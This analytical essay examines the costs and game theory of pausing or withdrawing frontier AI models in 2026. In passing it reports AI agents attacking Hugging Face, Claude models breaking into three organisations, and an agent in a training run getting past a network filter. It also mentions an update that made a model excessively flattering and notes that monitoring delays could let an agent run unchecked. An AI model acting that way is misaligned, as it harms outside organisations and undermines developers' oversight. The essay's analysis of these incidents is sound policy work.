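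The RAND model is of little use for judging a complete stop, because both countries keep building AGI even at the baseline pace. It also assumes that once one country accelerates, the other adds no danger by accelerating too. A careful country whose rival has accelerated therefore faces the full risk either way and might as well race, so the model rules out by assumption that slowing down alone could be worthwhile. It also treats the two countries as identical, although RAND mentions signs that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced systems.

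In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the danger as depending on whether the winner raced or paused. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses is safe but slower. Each state therefore has a higher threshold for pausing when its rival races than when its rival pauses.

Their formulas show that the thresholds for joining a pause and for pausing alone can be far apart. If two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, each should join a rival's pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Pausing alone makes sense only if it would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, both states would benefit from a mutual pause but would have to trust each other. Doubling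 the uncertainty in the model lowers the threshold for pausing alone to about 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to succeed.

A state with a large lead has less to fear from pausing. If it would win 90 per cent of races run on equal terms, it should pause alone once losing control would be roughly as bad as winning would be good. But its rival should keep racing, even against a paused leader, until losing control would be about 3.7 times as bad. The leader can therefore have good reason to pause while its rival still has good reason to race, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

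Their "pause" is also milder than a halt. A state that pauses at parity still wins the race about 18 per cent of the time, so the model probably understates how much a state would lose by halting completely. The 15 per cent risk is a judgement drawn from surveys of researchers. The team argues that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and safety summits. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, their summary for general readers, they concede that investment levels suggest the major powers still consider racing worthwhile.

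### More teams and more information

Developers can also cut corners gradually, without choosing between a race and a pause. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when teams don't mind who wins, to 1, when teams think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

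If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. When µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity, e, eliminates the risk with two teams and reduces it to 60 per cent with five.

When two such teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because the leading team knows how close its rival is and gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. This makes a pause harder to design, since developers need to know that their rivals have stopped, but learning how close those rivals are may encourage them to race. Independent inspectors could confirm that developers have stopped without revealing their capabilities.

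The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race that one team wins outright, and they leave out the revenue a team earns along the way and what it learns from a near miss. The teams in their model also differ in capability but not in character. In reality, the developer most willing to pause may be the one others would most like to see in the lead.

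The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* goes further and claims that no rational state could pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. Its author argues that the first state to build superintelligence could end the contest and leave nobody able to retaliate, and could prepare in secret because the work looks like ordinary software research. Since nobody can calculate the chance of secret cheating, the author recommends choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret. In the author's view, that rule favors cheating, because the sanctions or military strike a cheating state risks are less bad than losing permanently to another state that cheats.

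A commenter replies that a state which builds an uncontrollable system also loses. This is a strong reply, because it makes the worst case of cheating at least as bad as the worst case of pausing, so the argument from regret no longer favours either choice. The point about secrecy is harder to answer. The commenter suggests doing without the most advanced chip factories and giant data centres, which are difficult to hide, but the author answers that a better method might reach the same capability with less computing power.

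### What the laboratories have said

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The news outlet Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the first-mover condition, since a company with a lead loses less by pausing alone.

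In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and stated that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. A credible pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to take part, and rules about what triggers it and who decides when it ends. Verification would be difficult because a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo.

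A developer in an assurance game would make that promise sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma could make it too, because it would never have to keep the promise if nobody else paused first. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing the week before, and that some observers suspected hype. Even sincere promises may achieve nothing, because if every developer waits for another to pause first, nobody starts Granovetter's cascade.

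On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in full in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not call for a slowdown.

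OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to a count that thezvi reprints, signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's workforce, but only 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The statement is therefore better evidence of what senior researchers think than of what their employers would do. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone.

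The signatories' request fits an assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wanted tools to pace development, and Nolan reports that the laboratories wanted neutral guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. In an assurance game, proof that the others have stopped is enough for a developer to stop too. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also need to face a penalty for carrying on, because even with perfect proof that its rivals had stopped, it would gain by overtaking them.

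In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to work together, saying that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Such cooperation might break antitrust law. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. This was a cascade of statements, and a company gives up much less by endorsing a slower pace than by adopting one, so the laboratories may have had much lower thresholds for speaking than for stopping.

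### Does a costly pause persuade others?

A developer that wants its rivals to take a danger seriously could pause, because a warning is more believable when it is expensive to give. The economist Michael Spence explained this kind of signal in 1973, using education as an example. Employers can't see directly how able an applicant is. But if education is harder for less able people, a degree is evidence of ability even if the applicant learned nothing useful, because less able people would find it too hard to be worth getting.

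Suppose one developer sincerely fears its next model and expects a pause to spare it 6 units of harm. Another only wants attention and expects a pause to spare it 1. Either would also gain 3 units from good publicity. If a developer loses 2 units by pausing, both would pause, so rivals can't tell which one is sincere. If it loses 5, only the sincere developer would pause, and rivals can infer that its fear is sincere. If it loses more than 9, even the sincere developer would not pause.

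If a costlier pause is more convincing, the case for lowering the cost of pausing is weaker. With b at 10 in the first-mover condition, a pause costing 2 needs a 20 per cent chance of being followed. It doesn't meet the condition if it convinces so few people that the chance is only 10 per cent. A pause costing 5 needs a 50 per cent chance, so it passes if its greater credibility raises the chance to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that lowering the cost of a first pause can make it less likely to spread by making it less convincing.

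A believable signal could even change rivals' incentives. In the RAND model, countries stop facing a prisoner's dilemma once both rate the harm from a catastrophe above the gain from accelerating. A rival that sees a competitor give up revenue may raise its estimate of the danger. But a costly pause proves only that the developer believes the danger is real, and the developer could be wrong. Rivals would learn more about the danger from test results that other laboratories can reproduce, and publishing those results may cost less than pausing.

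UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, without waiting for a matching commitment. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, so the announcement gave rivals little new evidence of danger. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent that day, according to the Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, so investors did not treat the pause as a great sacrifice. By Spence's reasoning, a pause that the market rewards is a weak signal. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours with a policy proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people, rather than with a pause.

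Anthropic itself raised the main objection in June, when it wrote that a pause by one laboratory would change who the front-runner was without creating the wider deliberation the world lacked. Like other fears about losing a lead, this objection is weaker against a delay of weeks than against a long pause. If the developer that pauses isn't in front, the front-runner doesn't change.

When the leader pauses, the effect on risk depends on how much more careful it was than the team that replaces it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if one of five identical teams withdraws and nobody follows, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 75 per cent because the remaining four compete less fiercely. But if the most careful team withdraws, a more reckless one may win instead, and that could raise the risk by more than having one fewer competitor lowers it.

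A first mover can limit its losses by announcing a date on which it will resume unless others join. That makes c smaller and easier to estimate, and it gives the people arguing for a pause inside rival companies a deadline. But rivals then also know exactly how long they have to wait. Amodei left the length of Anthropic's delay partly open by warning that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. But the extension would depend on Anthropic's own safeguards, so a rival could not shorten the delay by joining it or prolong it by refusing.

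## What have pauses cost AI developers so far?

AI developers held back training or a release at least eight times in 2026 because of safety or security concerns, including Anthropic's delay in November. No developer has said how much money any of these cost, so the table includes only what the companies and the press have stated. It leaves out the delay of GPT-5.6 and the suspension of Fable 5 in June because the US government initiated both.

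| When | Developer | What stopped | What continued | What prompted it | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos-class models | Use by a few cyber-defence partners | Cyber safeguards were not ready | Much of a lead of several months |
| August (two weeks; largest run on hold until the 28th) | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models due for release; the largest planned run | Sales of existing models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | None |
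| Summer (several weeks) | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Other training | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | None |
| Disclosed in September (length unknown) | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Other releases | Safety and security concerns | None |
| Late September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | A research model reached the internet | None |
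| From 28 September (no end date) | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | None |
| November to January (at least six weeks) | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Smaller-scale research; sales | No incident, according to Anthropic | A "very substantial" delay |
| Announced 30 November (no end date) | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Weak detection of misuse | None |

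### Pauses that followed an incident

OpenAI paused some of its training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Path to Astra*, the company's September account, describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, six days later. The pause may have delayed Astra's release, but not by much.

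Anthropic's summer pause came after it announced in July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs before the announcement, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic then halted cyber evaluations by outside firms and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It disclosed both steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

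OpenAI had trouble again within a month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, as the Press Trust of India reported, paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause lasted about a week. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. This may cost more than the pause because it has no end date. A month later, the blogger thezvi was already anticipating GPT-6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so OpenAI may have decided to skip the troubled model instead of fixing it.

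A developer whose agents have just broken into another company would lose working time even without declaring a pause, because it has to find the fault, answer questions from the victims and the authorities, and avoid training the same behaviour into the next model. Only further losses are due to the pause. The developer also no longer has to guess the probability of harm, so these stops are easy to justify under the cost-loss rule. They are poor evidence of how much a developer will give up to pause before anything has gone wrong.

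Anthropic presents its November delay as a case of that harder kind. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei denied that an incident, or even a credible concern about one, caused the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

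Anthropic had told investors about the delay five weeks earlier, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the delay lasted more than a month and was meant to protect the company's model weights from theft. The filing also described how four of Anthropic's models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Those events may have mattered even if Amodei's statement is true, because a company may raise its standards after a summer of such incidents without a new one to prompt it.

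### The lead that Anthropic gave up with Mythos

The first of these pauses was also the longest. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

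Amodei did not say how many months or dollars the chunk was worth. He also had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large, because he was answering a critic with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. But in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that is right, Anthropic's advantage in this one skill lasted about eight months, and half of them had passed before most customers could buy the model, which supports his claim.

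Losing a lead matters because customers move quickly to new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites the prospectus as showing that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue. A model held back for four months goes on sale against rivals that are four months newer. It may be the best product available for less time, even if the developer sells it for just as long.

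Some of the lead may have had little commercial value. Anthropic could have faced enormous legal claims if criminals had used the model in March, because it is unusually good at breaking into computers. The cyber-defence partners did have access during those months, so the company could learn from their use and start building relationships with security customers. The pause therefore had a net cost smaller than the four months of lost sales, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

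### Staff and computing power

Anthropic's clearest loss from the November delay is the staff it moved to other work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. thezvi gives the company's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September, so 100 people are roughly 2 per cent of the workforce. They are a larger share of the few hundred or so who know how to build a frontier model, and they may not go back when pretraining starts.

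Anthropic benefits from this labour. Amodei said that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Much of this is a build cost, since the company could have done the same work without postponing anything. The postponement gave it time to finish before it had a more valuable model to steal.

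The published figures are not enough to work out how much research the safety work displaced. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that an earlier version of the prospectus gave no amount for safety spending, although Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive". The company has separately said that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing in a sample week in July. That figure can't show whether the delay changed anything without a matching one for December.

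Anthropic's computing contracts set an upper limit on the direct cost of its pause. A Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes puts its cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, and most of them can't be cancelled. Spread evenly, that is $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. But Anthropic kept using the chips to serve customers, and Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report on the essay, mentions a footnote in which Amodei said that smaller-scale work was continuing. The payments probably also grow as new data centres open, which would put the current bill below the average.

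Monitoring also uses computing power. By one reported figure, it takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers (inference means running a model after training). At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on running its agents would spend another $20 million on monitoring them. This expense continues for as long as the agents run, so if a developer can resume after a pause only with heavier monitoring, the restart cost includes the added expense of every later run.

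### How far behind six weeks puts a developer

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on it has been rising by about 15 points a year, or about 1.7 points every six weeks. In September 2026 the top two developers were 2 points apart, so the leader would have lost nearly all of its lead if it had made no progress for six weeks while the runner-up improved at the usual pace.

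Amodei reached a similar conclusion. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few" means three, six weeks is about half of the gap between American companies and 12 to 23 per cent of their lead over Chinese ones.

Anthropic's progress did not stop during the delay, though both calculations assume it did. Later training can still improve a model whose pretraining is finished, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to the footnote that Profile mentions, the smaller-scale work would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Any setback will also appear late, because a base model reaches customers months after it starts training. If training starts in January instead of November, Anthropic's score could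 keep rising throughout the delay and fall short only when the postponed model would otherwise have come out.

The true loss could also be larger than 1.7 points. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data this autumn. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the index also started to rise twice as fast, six weeks would be worth about 3.5 points. Up to September, the index had not sped up that much.

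The index also puts no value on security. A thief who copied the weights could erase the lead. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues that protecting the weights has become more important because Chinese companies now find it harder to learn from American models by copying their answers. If a theft would erase Anthropic's whole lead over China, a delay that uses up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead would, on average, preserve more lead than it loses if it cut the chance of a theft by more than 12 to 23 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from six weeks of work, but the calculation covers only the commercial lead, not any harm the thieves might do.

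### What rivals did in the meantime

Google kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and ranks the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, first on an independent index of coding agents. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 10 August, eighteen days before OpenAI restarted its largest run.

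These releases are weak evidence that anyone exploited a pause. Google must have trained its autumn models months earlier, and it would have released them whatever Anthropic did in November. A rival that wanted to exploit the delay would start a larger training run or hire away the idle researchers, and outsiders might not notice either for a long time. Meta also postponed a Muse model, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited in September while arguing that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

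Developers lose less ground when their pauses overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training during the summer, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by pausing alone. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler compared that period to a caution flag in Formula One, when the cars slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. The comparison is too generous to the AI companies, since no rule stopped the others from overtaking and nobody had agreed to slow down. Still, RogerDearnaley thinks OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn set it back about as much as the delay set Anthropic back. If so, the delay may not have changed which of the two companies was ahead.

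### The share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so the delay was the first AI pause by a listed company that does little except build AI. The shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day of the essay, but that does not support the conclusion that investors thought the pause would cost little, or that they liked it.

The shares were also joining MSCI's stock indexes that day, so the many investment funds that track those indexes had to buy them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported that the change would take effect at the close on 30 November. The shares were up about 7 per cent in the morning, 11 per cent shortly after one o'clock in New York and 16 per cent at the close. Index buying would produce a climb towards the close, but ordinary enthusiasm could too.

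Anthropic's shares were also volatile before anyone had read the essay. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German market report, reports that they fell from $111.50 at the first trade to a low of $73.85 on 25 November. By the last close before the essay, they had risen 24 per cent from that low. They rose a further 8.3 per cent on 3 December, when Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join another index. At Anthropic's valuation when it listed, the gain on 30 November was worth roughly $260 billion, or more than fifteen times its third-quarter revenue. No plausible view of a six-week delay could explain a gain that large.

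By then, the delay had already been in the prospectus for five weeks. A better test is whether investors still bought the shares after it was disclosed, and they did. Anthropic sold them at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed, and raised about $81 billion. But investors were paying for the whole company, and the price could have been much higher without the delay.

### Revenue and usage

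In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and that training delays could postpone revenue. A company selling shares has legal reasons to mention every risk it can think of, so the warning shows only that a loss was possible.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in 2026, from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, when revenue reached $16.8 billion. The company avoided its riskier training environments for a few weeks of the third quarter, but thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Opus models, objections to how Fable retains data, the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and possibly a seasonal dip. Those few weeks could hardly have mattered more than all these factors, especially as Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

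The pretraining delay cannot have reduced sales yet, because the postponed model would not have been on sale in November. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. At that rate, if the new model would raise sales by a tenth, a six-week delay would defer about $800 million. Anthropic could easily afford this, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. The loss would be much larger if customers signed long contracts with a rival during those weeks and never came back.

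The hold on new releases drew less attention than the delay of pretraining but could cost more. Amodei said that new frontier models would wait until Anthropic was better at detecting misuse, and he gave no date. More than four fifths of the company's revenue comes from models under six months old, so a hold that lasted into the spring would leave it selling mainly older models, which customers usually abandon. A hold of a few weeks after the November releases would cost almost nothing.

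### Can outsiders check a delay?

All these estimates assume that Anthropic actually postponed something. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a programmer who uses Anthropic's models, asks how anyone outside the company would know. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see the day training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. If a team planned to start on 15 November but could not have its data ready before January, its company could announce a six-week safety delay without giving anything up.

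A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, similarly suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its chips for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would expose a false claim made so publicly. A third, Afterimage, thought that Anthropic would be foolish to lose trust for so small a gain.

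The reply about whistleblowers is convincing if the claim is that Anthropic invented the delay entirely, because many people there must know roughly when the next run was due to start, and about a tenth of the workforce had signed the July statement on pacing AI. It is less convincing if the claim is that Anthropic exaggerated the delay. If the run would have slipped by three weeks for ordinary reasons, and Anthropic added three more for security, hardly anyone would risk their career to correct the figure.

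Tech Trenches itself agrees with the defenders that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus because it wanted to look like a normal business. In the essay, it had good reason to emphasize that willingness. A delay that appears in both is therefore probably real. Its length is less certain, since the prospectus gave only "more than a month" and the six-week figure comes from the essay.

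The blog's complaint about timing is weaker. Its author matches several years of warnings from Anthropic's leaders to product launches and fundraising, but admits having no proof that anyone planned the timing. A company that releases models every few weeks and raises money constantly will have a launch or fundraising near almost any date.

Outsiders can check a withheld release much more easily than a postponed training run. Anthropic announced Mythos in April but did not release it to the public until June, so customers knew the model existed and that they could not buy it. The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's training pauses are as hard to confirm as Anthropic's, but the incidents before them are well documented, which gives outsiders a reason to believe the company had something to fix.

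Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) after the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and they might be able to verify a pause. METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October and were still there when the company disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October. But their task was to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Tech Trenches notes that the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

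In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that evaluators are getting the access they were promised, because even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets to protect. But an evaluator needs very little access to confirm a delay, and start dates are far less sensitive than training methods. Anthropic could tell an evaluator the planned start date of each large run in advance, explain any later change, and let the evaluator publish only the length of the delay.

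## What does it cost to withdraw a model already in use?

A developer that pauses training bears most of the cost itself. After the July attack, stricter security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but customers could keep using ChatGPT. Withdrawing a model from the market also interrupts other people's work, sometimes at sensitive places such as hospitals and electricity companies.

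Developers also tend to discover the danger late. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that tests before release miss some hazards, and that users can make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools. By the time developers discover the danger, many other systems may depend on the model. Suppose a fault would cause $50 billion of damage, all of which withdrawal would prevent. If withdrawing the model in its first month on the market would cost society $100 million, withdrawal would be worthwhile once the probability of the fault exceeded 0.2 per cent. If withdrawing it a year later would cost $2 billion, the probability would have to exceed 4 per cent, even though the model had become no safer.

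### Measures short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy use "deployment correction" to mean any restriction a developer places on a model after releasing it. They sort these restrictions into five types, and who loses service depends on the type.

| Type of correction | Example | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking an account suspected of misuse | The account holder |
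| Limits on frequency | Capping the number of prompts per hour | Heavy users |
| Limits on capability | Filtering out code that looks like malware | Anyone who needs that function, including some harmless users |
| Limits on use | Banning the model from safety-critical systems | Customers in those fields |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market | Everyone |

A shutdown can go further than taking the model off the market. The developer can cut power to the servers or destroy the model and its data, and it can promise not to release the model again until an independent reviewer approves. None of these measures work on a model whose files are public, because the developer no longer controls access to it.

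A partial restriction saves money only if the developer can target it at the misuse. In the scenario O'Brien and colleagues use to illustrate a shutdown, attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that get past a company's filters. The company's own model starts giving out dangerous information, including a method for making airborne rabies. Software removes the users it catches, but the engineers can't close the gaps in the filters fast enough. The company considers keeping the model available to customers it has already vetted, but decides the attackers could break into those accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone and moves safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human operators. It restores the service only after training its defences against the leaked model.

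In a milder scenario, a company limits prompts per hour after agents built on its model have run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The limit lasts several months, but emergency services and energy firms that the company approved in advance keep full access. Drawing up such a list is part of the work of building a stop capability, and it makes a later restriction much less harmful to the people who would otherwise suffer most.

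### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic could not restrict access for foreign nationals alone, because it had no way to separate them from its other users. The Commerce Department's order reached it at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered even citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. American export controls can apply to people inside the United States because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

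The order did not cover American customers, but they lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 too. Fable 5 was the public version. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. The stop was meant to improve security, but it left those partners with weaker tools for finding software flaws. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

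The main substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not affect. The training company Enterprise DNA lists the price of Opus 4.8 as $5 per million tokens (pieces of text) that the customer sends and $25 per million that the model generates, half the price of Fable 5. Customers who switched therefore paid less for the same amount of text, but they got lower quality and perhaps lost time, if the weaker model needed more attempts.

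Suppose a customer spends $10 on Fable for a job worth $30 to it. If Fable is suspended, Opus can do the job for $5, but the result is worth only $22. The customer's gain falls from $20 to $17, so the suspension costs it $3. Without a fallback, it would lose the full $20. The fallback would save the customer less if it had to rewrite its software first. That rewrite can be as short as a few lines of code. A post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, shows a program that calls Fable 5 and, if the call fails, calls Opus 4.8. Customers who had written those lines before the Friday evening could have switched within seconds.

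A fallback must also be free of the fault that caused the withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues allow for removing earlier versions too if it is unclear whether they are safe. Opus 4.8 could stay in use because the order named only the two newest models. An order against all of Anthropic's models would have left its customers dependent on a rival and having to adjust to different prices and behaviour.

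Anthropic did not say in either of its statements on the suspension how much revenue it lost or whether it paid refunds. There are also no public figures for how much customers lost, or for how many moved to Opus 4.8 and how many went to a competitor. Anthropic kept at least some of their money, since a subscriber who accepts the older model for a few weeks pays the same as before.

Anthropic may have lost more from the timing of the withdrawal. On 12 July the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly in the same class as Fable. If so, Fable had at most 33 days without an equal competitor, and it was unavailable for about 18 of them. But the government had also delayed GPT-5.6 in June, so Anthropic's closest rival could not take full advantage of Fable's absence.

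According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter added before Fable's return blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that had alarmed the government, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Opus 4.8 answers those instead, so some customers who pay for Fable still get the fallback. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, technical staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power. These restart costs will continue long after the suspension.

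Whether the stop was worth its cost depends mainly on how much harm it prevented. The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had persuaded Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and the stop prevented so little of the harm that its cost would not have been justified however likely the harm was.

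That is the company's account, and the order gave no details of the government's concern. Officials may have feared that the technique would unlock far more than the report showed. Eighteen days without the model gave both sides time to find out, which has some value when the possible harm is irreversible. But Anthropic could have investigated the technique with the model still on the market, so to justify the withdrawal, officials would have needed a reason to think that serious misuse was likely within those weeks.

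### Does dependence make developers reluctant?

O'Brien and colleagues predicted in 2023 that companies might become less willing to withdraw models as more products came to depend on them. They gave two examples of easy withdrawals, both of models that hadn't been available long enough for anyone to rely on them. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it made things up.

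OpenAI's experience in 2025 mostly fits the prediction. In April it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. Users went back to the previous version, so they lost very little. In August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, and so many people complained that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. OpenAI had not removed the model for safety reasons, but the reversal shows how strongly users can resist losing a model they are used to.

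The evidence from 2026 is less clear. A letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI kept selling it. Dependence on the model could explain this. The reason may also be that the security around OpenAI's tests was weak, which was a good reason to stop the tests but not to withdraw the model.

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government stopped it, which is as long as Galactica lasted. Customers had hardly begun to build on it, yet Anthropic objected to recalling "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic also thought the danger was minor, so customers' dependence on the model can't fully explain its objection. Still, a company with that many users can put a new model into products they already rely on, and withdrawing it then becomes disruptive almost from the first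 day. The prediction probably needs amending, because the number of people a model reaches may matter as much as how long they have used it.

### Half an hour to check an alarm

When stopping is expensive, a principal will want to check an alarm before acting on it, and the danger may grow during the check. OpenAI's 30-minute rule limits the time for checking the most serious alerts. The 30 minutes start when the system issues the alert, which it is meant to do within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity by an agent. An agent could therefore run for about an hour after the first detection, even if everyone followed the rule.

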